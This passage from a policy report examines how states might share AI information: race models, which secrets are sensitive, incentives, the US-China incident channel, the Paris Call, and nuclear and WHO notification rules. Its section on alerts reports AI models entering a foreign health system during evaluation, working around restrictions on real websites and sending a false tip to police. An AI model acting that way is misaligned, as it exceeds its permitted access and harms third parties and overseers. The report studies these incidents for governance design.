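Private ownership doesn't remove the problem either. Coe and Vaynman expect inspections to be less threatening where civilian firms own the sites, as they do in most American AI development. But according to *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024), the United States rejected a method of verifying the ban on biological weapons because it feared exposing proprietary information. AI companies also have a lot of proprietary information to protect. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) adds the more general difficulty that states want to restrain a technology's military uses without giving up its valuable civilian ones.

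### What rivals do with the news

Even if nobody attacks, rivals may respond to a disclosure by working faster and taking less care. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the best-known model of this danger, in which several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum *μ*, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

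A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. If a rival succeeds, the team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between them, so at an enmity of 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. When *μ* is high, skill matters much more than cutting corners. Each team chooses the safety level that serves it best, given what the others are doing.

Armstrong and colleagues' formulas give the following chances of disaster for two teams:

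| Enmity (*e*) | Importance of skill (*μ*) | Teams know nobody's capability | Each knows only its own | Each knows both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 1 | 4 | 0% | 8% | 23% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

When each team knows only its own capability, weak teams take the risks, so if the winner is dangerous, both teams were usually weak. When the teams also know each other's capabilities, the leader sets its safety level at its lead divided by the enmity between the teams, up to a maximum of 1. At full enmity, a leader who is ahead by 0.3 chooses a safety level of 0.3 and so runs a 70 percent risk of disaster, however capable it is.

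The last row is an exception, because shared knowledge is safer than private knowledge when enmity is low and skill matters little. The column of zeros is less useful to a diplomat because it applies only if teams don't know even their own capability. (For some other values, such as full enmity and a *μ* of 1, teams run risks even without that knowledge.) Governments already know something about their own AI companies, so a regime would mostly move them from private to shared knowledge.

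In this model the team with the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, add luck. Their measure of "decisiveness", *m*, determines how much a lead is worth. If one state's score is 0.2 higher than the other's, its chance of winning is

1 / (1 + e<sup>−0.2*m*</sup>)

where e is the mathematical constant, about 2.718. This comes to 55 percent at a decisiveness of 1, 77 percent at 6 and over 99 percent at 30.

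The result depends considerably on how much luck affects who wins. In the high-enmity example that Emery-Xu and colleagues plot, public knowledge is more dangerous than private knowledge only when decisiveness, which is higher when luck matters less, is above about 6. Below that, public knowledge is safer. Two states that learn they are evenly matched have little reason to abandon safety if cutting corners would hardly improve their chances, and states that learn they are far apart compete less.

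The paper illustrates the model with four historical cases. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages. The United States believed it was far behind and hurried to build its own. By 1961 the United States had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had four. Better information might have slowed that race, but the United States learned of its mistake in 1961 and still expanded its arsenal to over 1,000 missiles by 1965, which fits the model rather poorly.

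The launch of Sputnik, the first satellite, is their example of public knowledge speeding up a close race. The Americans had given their own satellite programme low priority, but they launched a satellite within four months. South Africa, by contrast, built nuclear weapons in secret without setting off a race with its rivals. Under the non-proliferation treaty, most states without nuclear weapons have publicly accepted that they are behind and have stayed out of the race. There is only one case for each combination of large or small gap and public or private knowledge, so the cases illustrate the argument more than they test it.

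According to Emery-Xu and colleagues, a wider gap lowers the risk when enmity is low but raises it when enmity is high in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, an earlier model by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe. *Racing to Ruin* (2026) points out that the race in Armstrong and colleagues' model happens all at once, so nobody can watch a rival and respond. Real declarations would arrive every few months, and a state could slow down when its rival did.

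So openness should slow a race when rivals overestimate each other, when luck plays a large part, or when one side is well ahead and the two are not bitter enemies. It is likely to speed up a race between hostile states that are nearly level and believe a small lead will be decisive. The United States and China, perhaps only six months apart, may be close to that situation, though it is unclear how decisive a small lead would be.

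### Who chooses to speak

None of these models explains who would volunteer information. *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) models the choice to do so for AI laboratories, though a government would face much the same problem. In the paper's scenario, a laboratory finds proof that one of its AI models has a dangerous ability. A public warning would help others protect themselves, but it would also hint that the laboratory is ahead, and a competitor might bring forward its next training run in response.

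Laboratories with a valuable lead have the most to lose from publishing a warning, so they do it less often. In Ding's numerical example, 18 percent of advanced laboratories with proof of a danger publish a warning, compared with 28 percent of the others. The competitor speeds up after 61 percent of warnings, even though it accepts that the danger is real. If states behaved similarly, voluntary declarations would come disproportionately from countries that were behind, and a central body that relied on them would underestimate how far the most advanced AI work had progressed.

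A state with a large lead has another reason to stay silent: a rival that can't catch up may consider an attack. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, study how the United States could convince adversaries that it wouldn't use powerful AI to threaten their survival. Its promises would have to remain believable even after AI had made it far stronger and its leaders had changed their minds or left office. Reassurance is easier while adversaries doubt that AI could give any state such an advantage, or that the United States is about to get it. Precise evidence of a large lead could remove those doubts, so it may be the most dangerous thing to disclose, even though some race models treat disclosing it as calming.

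Governments also don't control all the evidence that other states use to judge their AI capabilities. Patell and Guest cite research finding that Chinese military writers repeatedly treated AlphaGo, a Go-playing program from the company DeepMind, as a sign of American state power.

### Which secrets matter most

Whether a state reveals its AI work depends heavily on what it would disclose. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, assess whether each kind of joint research could advance dangerous AI in general, help a rival catch up, expose other national secrets or create an opportunity for sabotage. They conclude that states could more easily cooperate on verification research and common safety protocols than on infrastructure and model testing.

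Their study compares areas of research, not entries in a declaration. Applying the same four questions to what a state might declare gives roughly this order, from least to most sensitive:

| Item | What a rival could do with it | A safer form of disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| Safety methods | Copy them, and sometimes get a more useful model too | Protocols based on common knowledge |
| Chip counts | Estimate the state's computing power | A national total |
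| Data centre locations | Direct spies, saboteurs or missiles | Sites built away from military bases |
| Test results | Judge how close the race is | Proof that a model stayed below a limit |
| Algorithms | Use them at once on its own chips | Seldom any |
| Model weights | Run the model itself | Proof that they are secure |

Safety methods are the first candidates for sharing because a state often gains when its rival uses them. In the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union the basic design of its permissive action links, devices that prevent unauthorised use of a nuclear weapon. The early versions were simple enough to explain without revealing anything sensitive about the weapons. In AI, however, a safety method can also make models more useful, as training them on people's ratings of their answers did. A state that shared the next such method might help improve its competitor's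 products.

Knowing how many chips a state has would not help a rival build anything. The risk comes from checking the count, because people inside a data centre may also learn about its security systems and hardware weaknesses, as Bucknall and colleagues note. The Open Skies Treaty offers one possible model. Its members could fly over each other's territory only with certified sensors of an agreed resolution, so each knew in advance how much the others would see. States could jointly develop similar equipment for data centres, though one of them might hide a flaw in it that would let that state fake compliance. Bucknall and colleagues suggest publishing the designs and paying outsiders to find such flaws.

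A country with satellites can usually locate the largest data centres, but an official list would still help an attacker, especially with smaller sites. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) describes a world in which countries hold back AI development by threatening to sabotage each other's projects. The threats work only if each side can see and reach the other's projects. A state that expected such a world might hide its sites to escape the threat, or reveal some of them to show that it had nothing worth sabotaging.

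Test results are harder to classify as safe or unsafe to share. A score for how often a model invents facts is harmless, while one for its skill at breaking into computers may reveal national secrets. Sharing the method can be riskier than sharing the score, because testers use special techniques to get the best performance out of a model, and a rival could use them too. For example, telling a model to "think step by step" once improved its results on many tasks. Models of AI races give another reason for caution, since a rival can judge from an exact score how close the race is, whereas a chip count allows only a rough estimate.

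Algorithms and weights are the most sensitive information because a rival can use them. A training method that halves the computing needed helps a rival as much as doubling its chips would, and nobody can take the method back once the rival has learned it. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, so a rival that obtains them can run the model without training it. Some developers publish their weights, which leaves nothing to protect for those models. Bucknall and colleagues think rivals could still agree on standards for protecting weights, and perhaps let outsiders confirm that the protection is adequate without seeing the weights.

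States could declare their chips and sites fairly safely, but other governments would most like to know what the newest models can do, which is riskier to reveal. This complicates any information-sharing regime.

### Rewards and penalties

Other states could reward honesty, most obviously with access to AI chips. A country that declared its data centres and admitted inspectors might get the right to buy chips that export controls would otherwise deny it. This approach has no real track record. One weakness is that a government that later left the regime would keep the chips the regime was meant to control. The offer is also worth less to a country that, like China, already gets chips through smugglers.

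The International Atomic Energy Agency helps its members with civilian nuclear power, and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons supports peaceful chemistry. Wasil and colleagues see such help as a way to encourage states to join, and suggest that an AI agreement could share safe applications in the same way.

Stafford and Trager's *The IAEA Solution* models a bargain of this kind, in which the leader in a technology race shares some discoveries and the laggard gives up the most dangerous work. They find that this can succeed where cash would fail, because a leader that pays its rival to stop advancing will eventually be so far ahead that it has no reason to keep paying. The rival foresees this and refuses the deal. Shared technology keeps the laggard close enough to resume the race if the leader stops sharing, which gives the leader a continuing reason to share. The bargain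 can work even when monitoring is imperfect. But when the prize for winning is large, it works only if the gap between leader and laggard is neither too wide nor too narrow.

The main evidence that rewards work is the non-proliferation treaty, which offered civilian nuclear technology to states that renounced nuclear weapons. Only nine countries have these weapons today, but it is hard to know how much the offer of technology contributed. Many states also had a nuclear-armed ally to protect them, and critics argue that civilian help gave some countries a basis for developing weapons. The treaty is also better evidence that rewards persuade states to join an agreement than that they make states' declarations honest.

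The alternative is to punish false declarations, which works only if they are discovered. If a false declaration has a one in five chance of being discovered, the penalty must be more than five times the gain to deter it. The cases that Wasil and colleagues collected give little confidence that states will be caught. An Iranian opposition group exposed Iran's secret nuclear work in 2002, and defectors exposed the Soviet biological weapons programme, which was not subject to inspections.

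Penalties had some effect on Iran. After years of UN sanctions, it agreed in 2015 to limit its nuclear programme and accept extensive inspections in exchange for relief. But the United States left the deal in 2018 and restored its sanctions while inspectors were still reporting that Iran was complying. Iran then began to reduce its compliance. Syria lost some of its rights under the Chemical Weapons Convention, but only after it had used chemical weapons. Penalties will probably give a state more reason to be honest if it believes that honesty will end them.

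In Ding's model, rewarding disclosures leads to more warnings but also makes the competitor more likely to speed up after each one. In the numerical example, a moderate reward nearly doubles the safety benefit of warnings. With a reward almost twice as large, most of that improvement disappears, and still larger rewards make warnings harmful on balance.

When laboratories can also report confidentially to defenders, without the competitor knowing, the chance that a public warning makes the competitor speed up falls from 61 to 8 percent, and the reduction in accident risk grows more than sixfold. For states, the equivalent would be a declaration that only the central body could read. The institute's November 2025 draft would make this difficult because it gives privileged access to the United States and China, and each would most want to keep its report from the other.

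## Alerts about AI incidents between governments

Warnings about accidents are the only kind of AI information that rival powers have begun arranging to share. In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to open a channel for AI incidents, and in November a group of other governments promised in Paris to share alerts.

### The channel between the United States and China

The United States and China held talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, but their delegations were badly matched. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* recounts that the United States sent technical experts while China sent political and foreign policy officials. Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping revived the idea in Beijing in May 2026 and reached an agreement during Xi's state visit to Washington in September.

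Each side published its own account. The White House's fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits and a "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents", according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). The Chinese account, which *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) attributes to the State Council, is nearly identical but uses "AI" instead of "SI". Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) lists the AI item seventh among the eight outcomes.

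Trump prefers the new term, "SI", because he thinks "artificial" makes intelligence sound fake. The difference could matter because an official might take "SI incidents" to mean only those involving the most advanced models. It is also unclear where an accident with a military AI system would belong. The two armed forces agreed to conclude a separate memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible.

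On 10 November the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said he also expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, but the meeting seems to have added little detail. Xi called for closer coordination on AI's security risks and for keeping AI under human control, and the two sides agreed to draw up an action plan for their overall relationship, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that Trump spoke against global AI rules at the same gathering. Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes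 linger*, describes new friction over US restrictions on AI chips and expects the two leaders to meet again in Miami in December.

Two days before the Shenzhen meeting, neither government had said publicly what would trigger an alert, who would staff the channel or what should happen after a message, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). The article cites Christopher LaRoche's argument in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that without shared criteria one side could mistake a technical fault for an attack.

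Staffing depends partly on which officials have the authority to act. In the earlier talks, the White House's National Security Council and the State Department led for the United States, while China's science, planning, internet and industry agencies had supporting roles, according to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* warns that the leaders' endorsement "produces a channel rather than a process" unless there are agencies able to evaluate models, define thresholds and authorise a response.

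An alert may also go unanswered. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, the US defence secretary asked to speak to his Chinese counterpart, who declined. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) argues that the two governments need a habit of talking before a crisis.

The usual model is the hotline that the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis. During the crisis, the Soviet embassy in Washington relied on a telegraph messenger to carry its reports, according to a 2024 Lawfare proposal for an AI hotline covering civilian and military systems. The 1963 line carried written messages, which are harder to misunderstand than a hurried telephone call, and operators tested it every hour by sending messages. An AI channel could copy both practices cheaply.

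### The Paris Call

On 9 November 2026, the French president, Emmanuel Macron, hosted about 50 leaders, executives and researchers, most of them by video, to agree the declaration in Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026). Six states signed at first: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. Ten companies also signed, including Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*). The United States did not sign, although Bessent joined the discussion, and neither did China, Google or Meta.

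The list remains open to new signers, according to Anadolu Agency's *Bazı ülkeler ve teknoloji şirketleri yapay zeka güvenliğine ilişkin bildiri imzaladı* (2026). By the next day, Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) also listed Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom, for a total of nine states. It listed only nine companies, leaving out Japan's Sakana AI.

The declaration's third and last commitment, on "information sharing, reporting and early warning systems", covers serious cyber incidents, cases where people lose control of an AI system, and "material precursor signals of serious harm". This is broader than the US-China wording, because a precursor could be a test result that worries engineers before any incident has happened. Alerts could pass between governments, between companies, or between a government and a company. Governments also promised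 confidential channels for whistleblowers.

The commitment lacks the precision a duty officer would need. The signers "recognize the value" of sharing timely information and of classifying incidents in the same way. They agreed to explore whether a cooperation mechanism would help and what it might cover. They set no deadline for sending an alert or for finishing this work. The French safety group CeSIA complained that the declaration is too weak to be effective.

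Still, the signers include several companies that would be first to know of an accident. The US-China channel connects only governments, and the US government would depend on private developers to report an accident to it.

### How an alert would travel

A working alert system would have to handle incidents like one in June 2026, when an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of Australia's Medicare Statistics Reporting Service during an internal training and evaluation exercise. According to EconoTimes, OpenAI found no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records. Neither the US-China channel nor the Paris Call's first six signers would have included both Australia and the United States, where OpenAI is based.

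A government alert about such an event would pass through five steps:

1. **Detection.** Someone at the company notices what the model did, perhaps from an automated monitor or the records of its actions.
2. **Report.** The company tells its national authority, which needs enough technical skill to judge whether the account makes sense.
3. **Decision.** Officials decide whether the event is serious enough to tell another government. Intelligence agencies may object if the message would reveal a weakness in software that they use for spying.
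4. **Message.** The sender identifies the model, what it did, whether it is still running, and what signs others should look for in their own systems. The receiver has to be able to confirm that the message is genuine.
5. **Response.** The receiver checks its systems, asks questions, and decides whether it believes that the event was an accident.

It is hard to convince a rival that an incident was an accident, because a government that had carried out a cyberattack could blame it on a runaway model. An alert is fairly good evidence of an accident if it arrives before the victim has noticed anything, but much weaker evidence if it arrives after the victim has complained, so a government that delays loses some credibility.

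Most of the delay in an alert can occur before any government knows about the incident. In October 2026, Anthropic reported in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* that its Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites, some belonging to US government agencies. In most cases the model had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic judged the impact minimal, but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

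In one of these cases, in July, the model Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police website, which marked it as spam. Anthropic took two months to detect and report the incident, a delay the police called "unacceptable", according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). The harm was small, but if the model had planted malicious code instead, the same delay would have left it unreported for two months.

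Faster alerts between governments would save little time if companies are slow to find and report incidents. If a company takes 60 days to find and report an incident, and governments then take three days to pass it on, a strict rule that cuts the governments' part to one day would reduce the total from 63 days to 61, or by about 3 percent.

Reporting laws have the same gap. California's SB 53, passed in 2025, gave developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it posed an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, also from 2025, allowed five days for a serious cybersecurity breach and two for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. These periods begin when the company learns of the incident, so they never start for a company that doesn't check what its agents did.

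A useful alert system would therefore need to require people to look for incidents as well as report them. It could require developers to record every action an agent takes on an outside system and review those records within a few days. It could also give website owners a public address for reporting suspicious agents, though the Philadelphia case suggests that many owners would mistake the agents' activity for spam.

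### The nuclear accident convention

A reactor at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, exploded early on 26 April 1986, and the Soviet government did not warn its neighbours. Two days later, radiation monitors at the Forsmark nuclear plant in Sweden detected radioactivity on a worker's shoes. Swedish officials questioned the Soviet government, which admitted the accident that evening.

Governments adopted the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident five months after the Chernobyl explosion. It applies when an accident releases radioactive material, or is likely to, and the material may cross a border in amounts that could matter for another state's safety. The state responsible must notify the countries that may be affected "forthwith", directly or through the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), and must also notify the agency. It must report the time and nature of the accident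 and, where appropriate, its exact location. It must also share what it knows about the cause, the likely course of events, the weather and protective measures. Every member names a contact point, and the IAEA keeps one open at all hours.

The convention leaves states some room to stay silent. It requires notice "forthwith" but sets no deadline in hours, and the state that had the accident judges for itself whether the release could matter abroad. The duty does not cover accidents with nuclear weapons, though states may report them voluntarily.

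Few nuclear accidents have tested the duty to notify other states. Japan reported the Fukushima disaster to the IAEA in 2011, but by then the whole world could see that something was wrong. A harder test came in autumn 2017, when monitoring stations across Europe detected radioactive ruthenium. In *Airborne concentrations and chemical considerations of radioactive ruthenium from an undeclared major nuclear release in 2017* (2019), Masson and colleagues concluded that the most likely source was the Mayak nuclear complex in Russia. Russia denied that an accident had happened there. Even if it had accepted the finding, it might have been able to argue that it didn't have to report the release, because the levels over most of Europe were too low to endanger health.

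The convention probably works best for accidents that a government couldn't hide anyway. Other governments' instruments can detect radioactive material that drifts to them, and its composition gives clues to its origin. An AI agent that visits a foreign website can look like any other visitor, so a government that concealed an AI accident would be less likely to be caught.

### The 24-hour rule for disease

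The World Health Organization (WHO) has a more exact rule. China first reported the SARS outbreak to the WHO in February 2003, about three months after it began. The international rules at the time required governments to report only cholera, plague and yellow fever, so they did not cover SARS, a new disease. Governments replaced those rules with the International Health Regulations of 2005, which cover any event that might become an international emergency, whatever its cause.

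A few diseases, such as smallpox and SARS, always require a notification. For other events, a government asks four questions:

- Is the effect on public health serious?
- Is the event unusual or unexpected?
- Is there a significant risk of international spread?
- Is there a significant risk of restrictions on international travel or trade?

If the answer to any two of the questions is yes, the government must notify the WHO within 24 hours of assessing the event. Governments should assess urgent reports within 48 hours, so the whole process should take no more than three days.

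A similar test could fill the gap in the US-China channel. The OpenAI model's entry into an Australian health system was arguably unusual and had already crossed a border, so it would have required an alert even though OpenAI found no evidence of serious harm. The false tip in Philadelphia was unusual but stayed within one country and had little effect, so it probably would not have required one. Officials would still disagree about what counts as "unusual", especially as such incidents became common, but they would be using the same four questions.

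The WHO can act on unofficial reports, such as news articles, without waiting for a government to come forward. It can ask the country concerned to verify them, and the country must give at least an initial reply within 24 hours. On 31 December 2019, the WHO's office in China picked up a public notice from Wuhan's health commission about cases of pneumonia. The WHO asked the authorities for information on 1 January 2020 and received it on 3 January, despite the 24-hour rule.

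The regulations cannot speed up a diagnosis either. The West African Ebola epidemic began in Guinea in December 2013, but doctors there did not recognise the disease for about three months, and the government notified the WHO in March 2014. For most of that time the 24-hour deadline had not started, just as the deadlines for AI developers do not start until somebody reads the logs and notices an incident.

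| | Trigger | Deadline | Who receives the alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| US-China channel | "AI incidents" or "SI incidents", undefined | None published | The other government |
| Paris Call | Serious cyber and control incidents, and precursors | None | Governments and companies, with details still open |
| Nuclear convention | A release that may cross a border and affect another state's safety | "Forthwith" | States that may be affected, and the IAEA |
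| Health regulations | A listed disease, or yes to two of four questions | 24 hours after assessment | The WHO |

### How other countries punished a prompt report

South Africa reported a new variant of the COVID-19 virus to the WHO on 24 November 2021. The earliest confirmed infection known at the time came from a sample taken about two weeks earlier, on 9 November. The WHO named the variant Omicron on 26 November. By then Britain had already suspended flights from South Africa and five of its neighbours, and the European Union and the United States soon imposed travel restrictions too.

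South Africa's foreign ministry complained that the bans amounted to punishing the country for its skill in detecting variants. The bans also delayed deliveries of the chemicals its laboratories needed to keep tracking Omicron, according to Tulio de Oliveira, one of the scientists who identified it. Dutch officials then found Omicron in samples taken in the Netherlands on 19 and 23 November, before South Africa had reported the variant. The restrictions may have given some countries a little more time, but they fell on the country that had looked hardest for a variant already present elsewhere.

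The health regulations were supposed to limit such reactions. A government that goes beyond the WHO's advice and significantly interferes with travel must give the WHO its scientific reasons within 48 hours. The WHO can ask it to reconsider, but there is no penalty for refusing. The problem was not new. *Impediments to global surveillance of infectious diseases* (Cash and Narasimhan, 2000) described heavy losses of trade and tourism after Peru reported cholera in 1991 and India reported plague in 1994.

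The AI equivalent of a flight ban would be a ban on a country's models, or a halt to its chip supplies. A government that expected this would compare the cost of reporting with the risk of being found out. Let *R* be the cost of a prompt report, *F* the cost if others discover a concealed incident, and *d* the chance that they do. On self-interest alone, the government reports if

*R* < *d* × *F*

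Suppose that reporting an incident would do a government 10 units of harm, and that being found out after staying silent would do it 30. (The numbers are invented, and a decent government would also count the harm to other countries.) If the chance of discovery is one in five, the expected harm from silence is 6, so the government stays silent. It would report if the regime halved the harm from reporting to 5, or raised the chance of discovery to one half, which would bring the expected harm from silence to 15. Outsiders will often fail to notice an AI incident, so a regime would have to rely more on lowering *R*, the harm from reporting.

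It could do so by restricting the dangerous thing instead of the country that reported it. If a version of a model has escaped its developer's control, other governments could block that version wherever it runs. Any wider restriction could expire after a week or two unless the government that imposed it published evidence for keeping it. If governments had followed this rule for Omicron, the Dutch samples would have been a strong reason to lift or redesign the bans within days.

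The first message could also go confidentially to the people who can repair the damage, with a public notice a few days later. Investors would then have less reason to panic before a fix was ready. But until then, the public would be using a system that officials knew to be dangerous. A fixed limit on confidentiality of perhaps 72 hours, which the sender could not extend alone, would reduce that problem without removing it.

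Aviation already protects people who report safety problems. Since 1976, NASA has received confidential safety reports from American pilots and other aviation workers on behalf of the Federal Aviation Administration. A pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days can usually avoid a fine or suspension, but this protection excludes crimes and accidents. Members of an AI regime could similarly promise not to use a prompt alert as grounds for trade penalties, while leaving late or false reports unprotected. The promise would be harder to enforce between states, since no court could easily stop the United States from tightening its chip controls a month after a Chinese alert and giving another reason.

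A low threshold for alerts would also help. If the United States and China exchanged notices of minor incidents every week, a single notice would seem less like an admission of fault, and the staff would know each other before a serious incident occurred. The IAEA has a similar system for nuclear events, and asks countries to report any event rated level 2 or above on its seven-level scale within 24 hours. But too many notices would make urgent ones easy to miss, so the receiver would need a severity scale to decide which to read first.

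## Passing on secrets about other states

An incident alert usually concerns the sender's own accident, but a government that reports another state for breaking the rules may expose the informant, intercepted message or satellite behind its evidence. *International Verification and Intelligence* (Acton, 2014) argues that effective verification of arms control depends on sharing intelligence, although doing so creates risks for both national agencies and the organisation that receives it.

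### Why a state that knows may stay silent

The political scientists Allison Carnegie and Austin Carson call this conflict a disclosure dilemma in *Secrets in Global Governance* (2020). Disclosure would give the state an incrimination benefit, the political advantage of exposing a rival's violation or clearing its own name. It would also have an adaptation cost, the harm done when others change their behaviour after learning what the state knows or how it found out.

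Suppose an engineer tells a foreign intelligence service that his employer is secretly training a model above the permitted size. If the foreign government publishes this, other states may press for the training to stop. But if only a dozen people knew about the project, the engineer's own government may soon identify him. Other laboratories with something to hide will tell fewer people about it, and the foreign government then loses intelligence on projects unrelated to its accusation.

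Publishing intelligence can also prompt a state to destroy the evidence. During the wars in the former Yugoslavia, Germany released drone photographs that alerted Serbian leaders to the surveillance, and they could then dig up the mass graves and scatter the remains. An AI project could probably adapt faster, since its staff can copy a model elsewhere in hours and move the chips in days.

Some evidence creates no dilemma. A state that finds a violation by its ally has little to gain from exposing it and keeps quiet, which gives members with good intelligence some power over who gets investigated. A government also loses little by publishing evidence that its target already expects it to have. Anyone can buy a picture of a large data centre from a commercial satellite company, so a government that uses such a picture as evidence reveals almost nothing about its methods. The dilemma is sharpest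 for evidence from informants, intercepted messages and hacked computers, which are also the only sources that can show what a project is for.

The theory covers companies' secrets as well as those of intelligence services. A cloud provider's billing records might show who was behind a secret training run, but competitors could use the same records to win its customers. Carnegie and Carson describe a trade dispute in which South Korea refused to give the European Union its shipyards' input costs, saying that disclosure would help their competitors. Outsiders could not tell whether South Korea was protecting trade secrets or hiding a violation. They would have the same doubt about an AI company that refused to open its records.

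### Cuba in 1962 and Pakistan in 1978

In October 1962, the United States published aerial photographs of Soviet missiles in Cuba. The photographs showed that the Soviet Union had broken a promise not to put offensive weapons in the Americas. They raised support for President John F. Kennedy at home and encouraged other governments to help press the Soviet Union to remove the missiles.

Carnegie and Carson quote two internal memos from March 1963 about the harm these disclosures did to American intelligence. In one, the CIA's Office of National Estimates complained that American intelligence had revealed so much about its work, from collecting information to advising on policy, that "the Soviets will know exactly what mistakes to avoid in the future". In the other, the Director of Central Intelligence circulated a damage assessment and accepted its conclusion that the disclosures had impaired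 American collection. The officials behind both memos were responsible for protecting these methods, so they may have overstated the damage. Even if they didn't, most governments would accept some loss of intelligence to get nuclear missiles removed from a nearby island.

The CIA and the State Department discovered belatedly in 1978 that Pakistan was moving quickly towards enriching uranium with centrifuges, according to the National Security Archive's *The United States and Pakistan's Quest for the Bomb*. Carnegie and Carson found that American officials recognised in internal debates that publicity would help other countries to stop or punish Pakistan, but the government still withheld what it knew.

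In November 1978, Secretary of State Cyrus Vance secretly told American diplomats in Western Europe, Australia, Canada and Japan to warn their host governments that Pakistan or its agents were looking for nuclear material, according to Dawn's *US lobbied to stop Pakistan nuclear drive*. The supplier countries' list of controlled exports covered equipment made specifically for nuclear use, but left out items that also had other uses, such as the inverters that a centrifuge plant needs. According to the Wilson Center, the United States and Britain worked case by case to persuade other suppliers to control these too. Quiet warnings suited this work because only a limited number of countries could supply the parts, but they would have been much less useful for persuading most of the world to punish Pakistan.

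Pakistan had never signed the non-proliferation treaty, so its plant did not violate the treaty. The United States may have had reasons for silence other than protecting its sources. One such reason, according to Carnegie and Carson's *The Spotlight's Harsh Glare* (2018), is that publicity can weaken the rules themselves. States that learn how common violations are may expect less disgrace for their own, and a state that learns of a neighbour's weapons programme may feel that it needs one too. Declassified documents showed that American leaders tended to hide what they knew about another state's nuclear programme when they thought it was irreversible and that others would follow, and to share it when they thought they could still reverse the programme.

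AI could easily produce the same pattern. A government that discovered a half-built secret data centre might publicise it, since pressure could still stop the construction. If the same government learned that a rival had already trained a banned model, it might say nothing, fearing that every other capable state would start training its own. A central body that could keep secret how the government found out would not help much in that situation, because the government would want to hide the violation itself.

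### Sharing less, or with fewer people

A state can try to avoid the dilemma by publishing its conclusion without the source, which intelligence officers call scrubbing. Carnegie and Carson see two flaws in this. The details that a service removes are often the ones other governments need to check the claim or investigate further. The accuser also usually has a stake in the outcome, so an audience that sees no evidence may reasonably suspect manipulation. If the United States announced that China had a secret training cluster but would not reveal where the cluster was or how it had found out, few governments could tell whether the claim was true.

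A state can instead show the raw evidence only to its close friends. That is enough when it needs help from a few countries, as the United States did with Pakistan's suppliers, but a near-universal regime needs help from many more. In Carnegie and Carson's example of a vote on the IAEA's board, American leaders might trust Britain and Australia with raw intelligence but also need the votes of Ghana and Estonia.

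The central body could also do its own spying, so that it would not depend on states to share their secrets. Few states would agree to that, because an organisation able to spy on their rivals could also spy on them. Scher and colleagues considered requiring such a capability in their draft agreement but rejected it as unprecedented and unnecessary, since states already have strong reasons to watch for dangerous AI projects. Their draft does not oblige members to spy either, and relies on the intelligence they choose to share.

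Carnegie and Carson propose an international organisation with a confidentiality system, meaning rules and infrastructure that limit who sees sensitive information. The state gives its evidence only to the organisation, whose experts check it and tell the other members their conclusions. The organisation needs to keep secrets well, and members need to believe its judgements are technical and fairly unbiased.

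By Carnegie and Carson's count, almost half of international organisations have some process for handling sensitive information confidentially. The International Monetary Fund, for example, sorts documents about countries' banks into three levels of secrecy. Their most encouraging example is the UN tribunal for war crimes in the former Yugoslavia. The United States was at first reluctant to give the tribunal intelligence linking top leaders to atrocities. After the tribunal improved its protection of confidential evidence, American officials shared more, which helped prosecutors indict the Serbian leader Slobodan Milošević.

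### The choice as an inequality

A state's choice can be reduced to a simple comparison. Let *b* be how much its evidence raises the chance of a good outcome, such as the closure of a secret project, and let *G* be what that outcome is worth to the state. Let *C* be the adaptation cost if the secret gets out and *r* the chance that it does. The state shares its evidence if

*b* × *G* > *r* × *C*

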